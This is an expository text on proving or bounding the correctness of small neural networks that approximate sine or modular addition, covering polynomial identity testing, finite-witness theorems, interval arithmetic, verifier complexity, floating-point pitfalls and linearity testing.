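For a small network with fixed weights and no randomness, the number of inputs determines whether checking them all is practical. Single-precision numbers have 32 bits, so there are at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, of them. At a million runs a second, testing a single-input network on all of them would take about 72 minutes. Testing a network meant to compute sine from −π to π requires only about half of them, because single-precision numbers are denser near zero. The check would give the largest error over all single-precision inputs in that interval, provided that the tester has sufficiently accurate sine values for comparison.

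A second single-precision input raises the number of cases to 2⁶⁴. Checking them all would take about 585 years, even at a billion runs a second. At the same rate, checking all 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would take more than 3,000 years, and adding a digit to both numbers would multiply the time by 100.

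## When a finite set of inputs settles an identity

We can't test every real number, but testing a few can be as good as testing them all if we already know enough about the function. For the false sine function, knowing a limit on the degree of the added polynomial was enough. The same reasoning can prove an identity from a few checks, and a version of it works for some neural networks.

### Polynomials

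A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, because each root r lets us divide out a factor x − r, which lowers the degree by one. If two polynomials of degree at most d agree at d + 1 different points, their difference has more than d roots, so it must be zero and the polynomials are equal everywhere. Take the equation

x³ − 1 = (x − 1)(x² + x + 1).

Both sides of the identity are polynomials of degree 3, so agreement at four points proves that they are equal for every real number. At −1, 0, 1 and 2, both sides equal −2, −1, 0 and 7, respectively.

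The proof depends on the degree bound, which helps only if it rules out some functions. Modulo 113, any function of two residues can be written as a polynomial of degree at most 112 in each variable, so knowing that a network's table of outputs is a polynomial doesn't help. If we knew that the degree was at most 3 in each variable, 16 correct sums on a 4 × 4 grid would prove that the network adds every pair of residues correctly. Training gives no such bound, but a tester can gather evidence of low degree by querying the network at related inputs.

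With n variables, a grid needs (d + 1)ⁿ points, and random inputs are much cheaper. The tool for this is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, also named after DeMillo and Lipton, who proved a version of it for program testing. Let P be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d (the largest sum of exponents in any term), with coefficients in a field such as the real numbers or the residues modulo a prime. If a tester draws each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S of values, then

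Pr[ P(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0 ] ≤ d / |S|.

The proof is by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, P has at most d roots. With more variables, we group the terms by powers of x₁. Let k be the highest power that occurs and Q its coefficient, a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d − k in the other variables. By induction, the draw makes Q zero with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If Q is not zero, P becomes a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, and the value drawn for x₁ is one of its roots with probability at most k/|S|. The two bounds add up to d/|S|.

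For example, consider the identity

(a² + b²)(u² + v²) = (au − bv)² + (av + bu)².

Suppose someone copies the last plus sign as a minus. The two sides then differ by 4abuv, a polynomial of degree 4. If the tester draws whole numbers from 0 to 999, the lemma limits the chance of missing the mistake to 0.4%. The true chance is 0.3994%, because the wrong equation holds only when at least one variable is 0. The chance that three independent draws all miss it is less than 1 in 15 million. The tester could be certain by checking a grid of 81 points, with three values for each variable, because both sides have degree 2 in each variable.

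This is far stronger than the 3/n bound, which allows for a function with rare errors, because a wrong polynomial of low degree is wrong almost everywhere on a large enough set of values.

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function, the activation, to the result. If the activation is a polynomial of degree k and the network has ℓ layers, the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most k^ℓ in its inputs, as Pardo and Sebastián (2025) show in *Erzeugungsgrad, VC-Dimension and Neural Networks with Rational Activation Function*. With squaring as the activation and ten layers, the degree is at most 1,024. If such a network has one input, correct answers on 1,025 different inputs would prove that it computes a given polynomial of degree at most 1,024. With twenty layers, the proof would take more than a million correct answers.

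### Five points for a trigonometric identity

The same method works for sine and cosine. A trigonometric polynomial of degree at most K is a sum of the form

T(x) = A₀ + Σ (Aₖ cos kx + Bₖ sin kx), with k running from 1 to K.

A sum of sines and cosines of x with whole-number frequencies up to K has at most 2K zeros in one period, 0 ≤ x < 2π, unless it is zero everywhere. Substituting z = e^(ix) turns the sum into powers of z from −K to K, and multiplying by z^K then gives a polynomial of degree at most 2K, which has at most 2K roots. Different points of the period give different values of z, so the sum has no more zeros than the polynomial has roots.

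Five checks are enough to prove that cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1 for every real x. The degree of a product of two trigonometric polynomials is at most the sum of their degrees, so cos²x has degree at most 2. The difference between the two sides therefore also has degree at most 2 and, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most four zeros per period. At 0, π/3, π/2, 2π/3 and π, both sides equal 1, −1/2, −1, −1/2 and 1 respectively, so the difference has five zeros in one period and must be zero everywhere.

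Four points are not enough for this argument. The false equation cos 2x + sin 2x = 2cos²x − 1 holds at 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, but at π/4 the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. If we also use the fact that both sides of the true identity are even functions, their difference is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in cos x, so it is enough to check three points with different cosines, such as 0, π/2 and π.

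Checking five points also proves sin²x + cos²x = 1. The addition formula for sin(x + y) has degree 1 in each variable, so checking it on a grid of nine pairs is enough to prove it.

These are proofs about the exact sine and cosine. The method works on a network only if we know that it computes a trigonometric polynomial of limited degree. For example, a network might receive sin kx and cos kx for k from 1 to 10 and output a constant plus a weighted sum of them. Then 21 correct answers at different points of a period would prove that it computes sine. Most networks have no such built-in limit, but many have a weaker property that also makes finite tests possible.

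### Networks with analytic activations

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Common activations such as tanh, the sigmoid and SiLU are analytic, and so is sine. A network built from them is an analytic function of its inputs and weights together.

Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, proved that finitely many inputs can tell such networks apart. Let f(x; θ) be an analytic family, where θ stands for q adjustable parameters. For almost every choice of 2q + 1 inputs p₁, p₂, …, the following holds for all parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂:

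if f(pⱼ; θ₁) = f(pⱼ; θ₂) for every j, then f(x; θ₁) = f(x; θ₂) for every x.

"Almost every" means that the exceptional lists of inputs have total volume zero, so a random draw from a continuous distribution avoids them with probability 1. A network with one input, one hidden layer of ten tanh neurons and one output has 31 parameters. A single list of 63 inputs is therefore enough to determine whether any two networks of this shape compute the same function.

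The proof rests on the Finite Witness Theorem of Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs*, which works by counting dimensions. Suppose that two parameter settings give different functions. The difference is analytic and not zero everywhere, so it vanishes only on a thin set. If an input has n coordinates, this set has dimension at most n − 1. Now consider all combinations of two such settings (2q numbers) and m inputs at which the two networks agree. Their dimension is at most

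2q + m(n − 1) = mn − (m − 2q).

The set of all lists of m inputs has dimension mn. When m is greater than 2q, the combinations have dimension less than mn, so the lists that fail to separate some pair of networks have volume zero. Dimension counts like this can fail for badly behaved sets, and Amir and colleagues devoted much of their work to showing that they hold for sets defined by analytic functions.

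The number 2q + 1 is nearly the smallest possible for a general theorem. For networks with sine activations, Sarangi and colleagues found lists of 2q − 2 inputs on which two different networks agree. They began with two networks whose difference has many zeros, then showed that if the inputs move slightly, adjusting the weights can restore the agreement, so the set of such lists has positive volume. For other activations, fewer inputs may be enough.

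Fewer inputs are also enough if the tester can record the output of every neuron. For tanh networks with ten neurons in the widest layer, eleven inputs determine all the weights, except for a set of networks with volume zero. The recorded values give linear equations for each layer's weights. But a tester with that much access could probably read the weights directly.

### Comparing a network with a known function

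The theorem compares two networks from the same family. Somebody who asks whether a network has learned sine wants to compare it with a known function g, which may not belong to the family. If g is analytic, one more parameter s brings it in:

h(x; θ, s) = (1 − s) f(x; θ) + s g(x).

The enlarged family has q + 1 parameters and contains both the network (s = 0) and g (s = 1). Almost any choice of 2(q + 1) + 1 = 2q + 3 inputs is therefore enough to determine whether the network equals g.

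Applying the Finite Witness Theorem directly gives a smaller number of inputs. Because g is fixed, only the network's q parameters can vary, so the dimension count requires only m > q. After training, when the weights are fixed too, one random real input is enough, because two different analytic functions agree there with probability zero.

| Comparison | Numbers that can vary | Inputs that suffice | With 31 parameters |
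|---|---|---|---|
| Any two networks in the family | 2q | 2q + 1 | 63 |
| Any network in the family and a fixed g | q | q + 1 | 32 |
| One trained network and a fixed g | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The advantage of the longer lists is that the tester can publish them before training. For almost every list of q + 1 inputs, any network in the family that matches g on the whole list equals g everywhere, even if it was trained on those inputs. The 3/n bound doesn't hold for a network trained on the test inputs.

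The exceptional lists can still matter if a person picks the inputs. Straight lines ax + b have two parameters, and three randomly chosen points on the sine curve almost never lie on a line. But sine is 0 at 0, π and 2π, so the line y = 0 matches it at all three.

### ReLU networks

The popular activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is not analytic because its graph has a corner. Three ReLU neurons are enough to make the function

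max(x − c + ε, 0) − 2 max(x − c, 0) + max(x − c − ε, 0).

The hat function rises to height ε at c and is zero outside the interval from c − ε to c + ε. Sarangi and colleagues use it to show that no finite list of inputs can identify all ReLU networks, because a narrow enough hat always fits between the test points. If the points are 0.01 apart, a hat with ε = 0.004 fits midway between two of them, and multiplying it by 250 makes its height 1. Adding it to a correct network gives another network that is right at every test point and wrong by 1 at c. The dimension count fails because the hat and the zero function are different but agree outside a short interval.

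Random test inputs can still give a statistical guarantee if the target is itself a ReLU network of the same shape as the one being tested and the weights lie in a bounded range. Sarangi and colleagues give a number of inputs after which, with high probability, every network of that shape that matches the target on all of them also matches it on all but a small share of the distribution. For the 31-parameter shape with ReLU neurons, their formula requires about 470,000 inputs to limit the share to 1% with 95% confidence. The 3/n bound requires only 300, but it applies to one network chosen independently of the test, whereas the larger number covers every network of that shape at once, including those trained on the test inputs. A network that passes could still differ from the target by a hat over 1% of the inputs.

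### Rational activations

Pardo and Sebastián study correct test sequences for neural networks with rational activations, which are quotients of two polynomials, such as t/(1 + t²). When used to test whether two networks are equal, a correct test sequence is a list of inputs chosen so that any two different functions from the given classes disagree on at least one input.

Let L be the number of neurons in each network and S the largest number of inputs to any neuron, counting the constant term. Pardo and Sebastián show that 12LS random points from a suitable finite set, such as a large enough grid of whole numbers, very probably form a correct test sequence. In the example with ten hidden neurons, L and S are both 11, so the list has 1,452 points, many more than the 63 for analytic families. With the activation t/(1 + t²), the points must come from a range of at least 27 million whole numbers,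 and perhaps many more, because the condition on the range includes an unspecified constant. The chance that the list fails is then below 10⁻²⁶. The required range grows exponentially with the number of layers.

A computer can carry out this test without rounding, because every floating-point weight is a fraction and so the network's output at a whole number is also a fraction. The fractions grow longer with every layer, which limits the method to small networks. The result would apply only to the network in exact arithmetic.

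### Why ordinary tests don't get these guarantees

All of these theorems require exact agreement, which is impossible for many networks. A tanh network with one input approaches a constant as x grows, whereas sine keeps oscillating. Two analytic functions that agree on an interval agree everywhere, so no tanh network equals sine even between −π and π. The single-input test in the table would correctly reject every tanh network, including one with an error of a billionth. Testers therefore accept answers within some tolerance, which the theorems don't cover.

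The softplus activation, log(1 + eᵗ), is an analytic version of ReLU with a rounded corner, which large weights can make as sharp as we like. With weights of a million, three softplus neurons can make nearly the same hat as before. Since this hat is analytic, it is not exactly zero at the test points, so in exact arithmetic a random test point would reveal it. But its value at the nearest test points is below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in double precision. The network would therefore get a perfect score on the test even though it is wrong by about 1 between two test points.

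Amir and colleagues met a milder form of this problem when they used networks with random weights to distinguish the nodes of 600 graphs. With analytic activations, the networks always separated the nodes that a standard graph algorithm separates. The values for different nodes typically differed by about 0.1, but the closest differed by only about 10⁻⁷, roughly the limit of single precision. Amir and colleagues have no bound on how many bits a computer would need to distinguish such values.

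The number of inputs is less of an obstacle for small networks. Comparing a network of 6,080 parameters, the size of one of the first AdderBoard entries, with a fixed function would take 6,081 inputs. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, it would take more than 7 billion. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that 2q + 1 is much larger than the number of inputs researchers use to characterize networks in practice. Their own experiments used 16 to 256 inputs.

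The theorems offer little help with modular addition. The networks of Kvinge and colleagues take symbols as inputs, so a tester can't feed them random real numbers in the ordinary way. The networks' answers also jump from one residue to another instead of varying analytically. Testing a network on all 12,769 input pairs is simpler and proves more.

Testing a network that approximates sine at a finite set of points doesn't show how fast its output can change between them. A limit on this rate would rule out a tall, narrow spike, but with it we could only bound the network's error, not prove that the error is zero.

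## Trigonometric functions on a continuous domain

No ordinary neural network equals sine on any interval, so the most anyone can prove about a network that approximates sine is a bound on its error. In a ReLU network, for example, each neuron outputs a straight line with one bend. Adding neurons and layers produces more bends but no curves, so the graph of a network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces. No stretch of the sine curve is straight, because its second derivative, −sin x, is zero only at multiples of π. Each piece can therefore meet the curve only at isolated points, so the network equals sine at only finitely many inputs between 0 and 2π.

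The claim f(x) = sin x for every x is thus false for every ReLU network, and nobody needs a test to refute it. The claim worth testing is

|f(x) − sin x| ≤ ε for every x in [0, 2π],

where the tester states both ε and the interval.

### How closely straight pieces can follow a curve

A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a curve. If the points are a horizontal distance h apart, the chord's error between them is at most

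h² · max|f''| / 8,

where f is the curve and f'' its second derivative. For f(x) = x² between a and b, the chord lies exactly (x − a)(b − x) above the curve. This is largest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4, and since f'' = 2 the bound also gives h²/4. Lowering the chord by half its largest error halves the error, to h²·max|f''|/16, and no other line does better on x².

Sine's second derivative never exceeds 1 in size, so a chord of width h stays within h²/8 of the curve. Twelve equal chords from 0 to 2π give an error of at most 0.034. Getting the error below 0.001 takes 71 chords, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 3.2 times as many. For a function of two variables that curves in both directions, such as sin x + sin y, a tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many linear pieces.

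Trained networks place their linear pieces less well. Rocha and colleagues trained a network with twelve hidden ReLU units to trace the unit circle by outputting the cosine and sine of the input angle. The outputs trace a twelve-cornered polygon whose radius is off by up to 0.08, whereas a regular twelve-sided polygon of the best size would be off by at most 0.017. The outputs therefore violate sin²x + cos²x = 1. Where the radius is off by 0.08, the sum of the squares is about 0.85 if the radius is too small and 1.17 if it is too large.

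More training could shrink this failure but never remove it. As the angle changes, a ReLU network's output moves in straight segments, and a point moving in a straight line can't stay on a circle. The only ReLU networks that satisfy the Pythagorean identity exactly for every angle are therefore those that give the same output for every angle. A test that required exact equality would pass these constant networks and fail every network that approximates sine and cosine well.

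In 24 other runs, Rocha and colleagues found that the largest error was 1.3 to 14.9 times the smallest possible for the number of equal pieces the network used. More data helps mainly by improving where the bends go. With twelve hidden units and the target x² between −3 and 3, going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12.

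### A grid and a limit on the slope

To turn a finite test into a bound for every x, the tester needs to know how fast the error can change. Let g(x) = f(x) − sin x. A Lipschitz constant for g is a number L such that

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all x and y in the interval.

If the test points are h apart, every x lies within h/2 of one of them, so the network's error at x exceeds the largest error on the grid by at most L·h/2, where L is an upper bound on how fast the error changes with x. With L = 3 and h = 0.001, the excess is at most 0.0015. If the network is within 0.002 of sine at each of the roughly 6,300 grid points between 0 and 2π, it is within 0.0035 of sine on the whole interval.

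The constant L has to come from the weights. An estimate from the slopes between test points would still rely on sampling, and would miss the slope of 250 in the hat function that fitted between test points 0.01 apart. Sine's slope is at most 1, so L = 3 is valid if the network's slope never exceeds 2. A ReLU neuron multiplies the slope it receives by 0 or 1, so it can't increase the slope, and multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch an input gives a valid limit for the whole network. This limit is often far too high, because it assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as possible at the same place. With a limit of 1,000 on the network's slope, the same margin of 0.0015 would require about 2.1 million grid points.

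### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic runs the network on a whole range of inputs at once by replacing each number with an interval that is certain to contain the true value. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. Because tanh is an increasing function, applying it to the two endpoints of an interval gives the endpoints of the result. The final interval contains every output the network can give on that range, though it may be too wide. For example, x − x on [0, 1] comes out as [−1, 1], because the subtraction rule does not account for both terms being the same x. Dividing the domain into shorter ranges reduces this excess.

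*Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) includes a tutorial by Qi that applies the method to a network with 32 tanh neurons. Qi trained the network to solve the differential equation −u''(x) = π² sin πx with u(0) = u(1) = 0, whose solution is sin πx. The residual is the difference between the two sides of the equation when the network's output replaces u. Its typical size (the root mean square) at the 50 training points was about 0.019. Qi then split [0, 1] into 10,000 subintervals and bounded the residual on each, which proved that it is at most 0.077 everywhere on [0, 1], four times the sampled figure. The residual is largest at 0 and 1, just outside the range of the training points, which ran from 0.01 to 0.99.

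The certificate bounds the residual of the differential equation, and the chord bound converts this into a bound on the network's error in approximating sin πx. Let e be the network's output minus sin πx. Apart from its sign, e'' is the residual, so its size never exceeds 0.077. On an interval of length 1, e stays within 0.077/8, or 0.0096, of the chord that joins its values at 0 and 1. The network's uniform error is therefore at most 0.0096 plus the larger of its errors at those two points. On a fine grid, Qi found a largest deviation from sin πx of only 0.0009. The certified bound is about ten times looser, but it also covers the points between grid points.

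Qi kept the network shallow because the excess width of the intervals builds up from layer to layer. Some networks avoid this problem. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* that for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any tolerance, there is a network whose interval bounds match the function's true range to within that tolerance. The network can use ReLU, tanh or almost any other common activation. But their construction takes exponentially many neurons, and they proved that no efficient construction exists under a standard assumption in complexity theory. A trained network may well approximate sine closely and still have loose interval bounds.

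### Complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a region. Interval arithmetic is incomplete, so it may fail to prove a true statement. A complete verifier always finishes with either a proof or a counterexample, at least in exact arithmetic.

Each neuron in a ReLU network either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons do which, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and a complete verifier can use linear programming to determine whether any input with that pattern violates the claim. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ patterns, so practical solvers try to rule out many at a time. Sine isn't linear, but the tester can enclose it between straight lines on short subintervals, with an error of at most h²/8 for subintervals of width h.

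No known method is fast for every ReLU network, because the problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, explains the proof, which starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃". The network takes one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", it computes

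1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃),

which is 0 if all three inputs are 0 and 1 if at least one of them is 1. For "not X", the network uses 1 − x. Adding up the results for k clauses gives k exactly when the choice satisfies all of them. Real inputs could also take values such as 0.5, so a second output for each variable computes

ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5,

which is zero only at 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether any input makes the sum k and all the second outputs zero has solved the puzzle.

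This network needs many inputs, and a sine network has only one. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (October 2026) that the problem remains NP-hard for deep ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four neurons per layer. Their proof encodes all the truth values as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. For two variables, the four codes are 0.3125, 0.4375, 0.8125 and 0.9375. The first layers compute a function that is zero only very close to a valid code, and later layers extract the digits one by one and check the clauses. With 100 variables, the one input that matters could be near any of 2¹⁰⁰ codes. The grid method doesn't help, because the network's slopes grow exponentially with depth. With one neuron per layer, verification takes only polynomial time. The cases of two and three neurons remain open.

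These results describe the worst case as networks grow, so a tester can still check a particular small network. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n ReLU neurons has at most n + 1 straight pieces. On each piece, the network's error against sine is largest either at an endpoint or where cos x equals the slope of the piece. The tester can therefore calculate the uniform error of a twelve-neuron network by checking a short list of points.

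For tanh and sigmoid networks, nobody knows whether an algorithm could decide every exact claim, even with unlimited time. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that this question is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's open problem about arithmetic with the exponential function. Interval arithmetic can still prove many individual claims about such networks, as it did for Qi's.

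### When rounding breaks a certificate

Most proofs about networks treat every number as exact, whereas computers round after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision when the computer rounds downward and works from left to right. Subtracting before adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Both the precision and the order of operations can therefore change a network's output, and *TAO* (2025) notes that the order can vary on the systems that run networks in practice.

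Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding error can invalidate real certificates. A complete verifier had certified that small changes to certain inputs would not alter a trained network's answers, but Jia and Rinard found small changes that did. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier has to allow for rounding in both its own calculations and the network's.

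Qi's program does this by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The certificate still depends on the software's tanh and sine functions being accurate to the last digit. Anyone running the network in single precision would need to add a further allowance. This allowance is tiny compared with an ε of 0.001 for a small network with moderate weights, but it can be much larger when big numbers nearly cancel, as in the example with 2⁵³.

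### All real numbers

A certificate on [0, 2π] gives no guarantee outside that interval. A ReLU network has finitely many straight pieces, so for large enough x its output is ax + b. If a is not zero, the error grows without limit. If a is zero, the output stays at b while sine oscillates between −1 and 1, so the uniform error is at least 1 + |b|. No ReLU network can therefore have a uniform error below 1 on the whole real line, and a network that outputs 0 everywhere already has an error of exactly 1. The same limit applies to tanh networks, because their outputs approach a constant as x grows.

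Trained networks usually become linear soon outside the range of their training data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) reports that ReLU networks do so almost immediately, and proves that those with one hidden layer quickly approach a straight line in every direction from the origin. Rocha and colleagues found similar behavior with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use. A GELU network trained on x² between −3 and 3 gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

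A ReLU network can approximate cosine on a very long interval, as long as the interval is finite. Two neurons can compute |x − c|, which folds the number line at c. The cosine curve is symmetric about every multiple of 2π, so folding an interval of 2, 4, 8 or more periods at its midpoint halves its length without changing any cosine. Twenty folds reduce about a million periods to one, which a small network can approximate. But a network that can represent such a function will not necessarily learn it. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but would not produce the other 47 teeth after training on three.

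### Networks with built-in periodicity

A network can cover the whole line by using sine as its activation. A single neuron that computes sin(wx) equals sine everywhere if w is exactly 1. If training ends at w = 1.001, the error is small near zero, but by x ≈ 3,142, about 500 periods out, the neuron's output is close to −sin x and the error reaches nearly 2. No finite test with a tolerance can confirm that w is exactly 1, so such a test cannot establish that the neuron equals sine everywhere.

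With range reduction, the program replaces x by its remainder after division by 2π and gives the remainder to the network. Sine has the same value at both numbers, so in exact arithmetic a certified error bound of ε on [0, 2π] holds for every real x. On a computer, the single-precision value of 2π is off by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, which adds up to 0.17 after a million periods, so the reduction step needs more digits than the network does.

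Knowing a function's period isn't enough to determine its values everywhere if the training data covers only part of a period. In one experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the target depended on u = x² + y² and repeated whenever u increased by 2π. The training data covered u from 1 to 4.84, about 61% of a period. For points with u between 4.84 and 16, subtracting multiples of 2π brought 56.3% into the training range. The rest fell in the part of the period that the data had missed.

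### Richardson's theorem

Periodicity also makes some general questions about sine undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) shows, for example, that the training problem for neural networks becomes undecidable when they can use sine as an activation.

The best-known result of this kind is a theorem Daniel Richardson proved in 1968. *Undecidable problems* (2012) presents a later, sharper version, which covers all functions of one real variable x that can be built from x and the integers with addition, multiplication and sine. No algorithm can decide, for every such function f, whether f(x) ≥ 0 for all real x. This is equivalent to deciding whether |f(x)| = f(x) for all real x, so no algorithm can decide every identity between expressions that may also contain absolute values.

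The proof relies on another undecidable problem, Hilbert's tenth, which asks whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. The function sin πx is zero exactly when x is an integer, so it can penalize all other values. Given a polynomial p, the proof uses

−2 + 4p(x₁, …, xₙ)² + G(x₁, …, xₙ)·(sin²πx₁ + … + sin²πxₙ),

where G is a positive polynomial that grows very fast. At an integer solution of p = 0, the expression equals −2. If there is no such solution, it stays above 1 everywhere. An algorithm that could always tell these two cases apart would solve Hilbert's problem. Further steps replace sin πx with sin x and combine the n variables into one.

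According to *Symbolic Mathematical Computation 1965--1975* (2025), Richardson's theorem was somewhat controversial at first because he had included the absolute value. Neural networks can easily express that function, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

The theorem rules out a single procedure that correctly decides, for any two expressions of this kind, whether they are equal for all real x. It doesn't make any particular identity unprovable, and it allows procedures for narrower classes. Five checks still prove cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, because both sides are trigonometric polynomials of known degree. Without absolute values, the expressions are analytic, so in exact arithmetic one random real input would settle an identity with probability 1. The remaining difficulty is telling whether a computed number is exactly zero or just very small.

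The theorem also doesn't rule out an algorithm for deciding claims with a tolerance on a bounded interval. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) proves that an algorithm can decide such claims up to any chosen margin δ > 0, for all functions that a computer can calculate to any required precision. These include sine, tanh and ReLU, and therefore the networks built from them. For a network f and the interval [0, 2π], the algorithm always finishes and correctly returns either that |f(x) − sin x| ≤ ε for every x in the interval or that the error is at least ε − δ somewhere. If the largest error is between ε − δ and ε, it may return either answer.

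## Testing an equation on the network's own outputs

To certify a sine network, a tester needs accurate values of sine for comparison. Without them, a tester can still check whether the network's outputs at related inputs satisfy an equation. The consistency rate for commutativity comes from such checks, which compare the outputs for (a, b) and (b, a) without computing the sum. If the target is commutative and the outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong.

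### What an equation leaves open

The more functions satisfy an equation, the weaker this check is. Requiring f(a, b) = f(b, a) leaves 6,441 entries of a table modulo 113 free to vary independently, so 113^6,441 tables are commutative. The Pythagorean identity is also a weak test. Every point (u, v) on the unit circle satisfies u² + v² = 1, so a network can pass even if it outputs the cosine and sine of the wrong angle for every input.

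Other equations allow far fewer solutions. If f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all residues modulo a prime p, then f(2) = 2f(1), f(3) = 3f(1) and so on. Every solution therefore has the form f(x) = cx, where c = f(1).

D'Alembert's equation,

f(x + y) + f(x − y) = 2f(x)f(y),

comes close to characterizing cosine. Polyanin (2004), in *D'Alembert Equation*, lists the solutions cos(Cx), cosh(Cx) and 0, where C is any constant, and no other continuous function satisfies the equation for all real x and y. Knowing that f(1) = cos 1 rules out 0 and cosh(Cx), but C could still be 1, 1 + 2π or 1 + 4π. The correct value at √2 rules out every frequency except 1 (and −1, which gives the same function).

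| Equation | Solutions | Known values that settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| f(a, b) = f(b, a) modulo 113 | all 113^6,441 symmetric tables | 6,441 |
| u(x)² + v(x)² = 1 | any point on the circle at each x | the angle at every x |
| f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) modulo a prime p | cx | f(1) |
| f(x + y) = f(x)f(y), continuous | e^(Cx) and 0 | f(1) |
| f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) for positive numbers, continuous | C ln x | f(2) |
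| d'Alembert's equation, continuous | cos(Cx), cosh(Cx) and 0 | for cosine, f(1) and f(√2) |

Equations with several unknown functions can have additional solutions. Ebanks and Stetkær (2015) discuss f(x + y) − f(x − y) = 2g(x)h(y), which holds when f(x) = cos x, g(x) = −sin x and h(x) = sin x. A network that outputs the same f but −2 sin x for g and ½ sin x for h also satisfies it.

### The linearity test

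Checking an equation at random inputs can also miss large errors, because the equation may hold at almost every input for a network that is far from every true solution. Suppose the target is f(x) = x modulo 113, and the tester checks whether f(x + 1) = f(x) + 1. A function that returns x for inputs up to 56 and x + 1 for larger ones is wrong on 56 of the 113 inputs, but it fails the check at only two, 56 and 112. With a larger prime, random checks would almost never find the two failures.

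Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found that the equation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) doesn't have this weakness. Their linearity test works as follows:

1. Pick x and y independently, with every residue equally likely.
2. Run the network on x, y and x + y.
3. Record a failure if f(x) + f(y) ≠ f(x + y).
4. Repeat with new values.

The function with the jump fails this test on 62% of pairs. In general, if the share δ of pairs that fail is below 2/9, some linear function g differs from f on at most 3δ/2 of the inputs.

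Don Coppersmith's proof, which Kiwi, Magniez and Santha describe in *Approximate Testing with Error Relative to Input Size*, constructs g by majority vote. For a fixed x, each y gives the vote f(x + y) − f(y), and g(x) is the most common vote. Two random votes, from y and z, agree if f(x + y) + f(z) and f(x + z) + f(y) both equal f(x + y + z). Each of these equations is an instance of the linearity test on a random pair, so the votes disagree with probability at most 2δ, which is less than 4/9. If the most common vote had a share of 2/3 or less, two random votes would disagree with probability at least 4/9, so its share must be more than 2/3 at every x.

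To see that g is linear, let x and y be any inputs and choose z at random. Then f(x + z) − f(z) is a vote for g(x), f(z) − f(z − y) is a vote for g(y), and their sum, f(x + z) − f(z − y), is a vote for g(x + y). Each vote differs from the corresponding value of g with probability below 1/3, so for some z all three votes match, and g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y). Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), the test fails for more than 2/3 of the choices of y, so such inputs make up at most 3δ/2 of the domain.

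The limit of 2/9 can't be raised for all moduli. In Coppersmith's example, which Rubinfeld and Chronis (2006) include in *Lecture 2*, the modulus is a power of 3 and the function rounds each input to the nearest multiple of 3. The equation fails only when both inputs are rounded in the same direction, which happens for 2/9 of pairs, yet no linear function agrees with this function on more than a third of the inputs. Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues show a stronger result for functions from strings of bits to a single bit in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*. For these functions, the share of failing pairs is at least the share of inputs on which the function differs from the nearest linear function.

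The theorem also gives the number of trials needed. If a network differs from every linear function on more than 2% of inputs, more than 1.33% of pairs fail, so 224 trials, or 672 runs of the network, would produce at least one failure with probability above 95%. Comparing outputs with known correct values takes only 149 runs to establish a 2% limit, but that limit is on errors against the target function, not on distance from the nearest linear function. According to *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024), any linearity test needs on the order of 1/ε queries to detect a distance of ε, so the three-query test is optimal up to a constant factor. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the domain. *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations* (2025) extends the result to an adversary who can erase or corrupt t of the function's values after each query, in which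 case a modified test needs on the order of 1/ε + log t queries.

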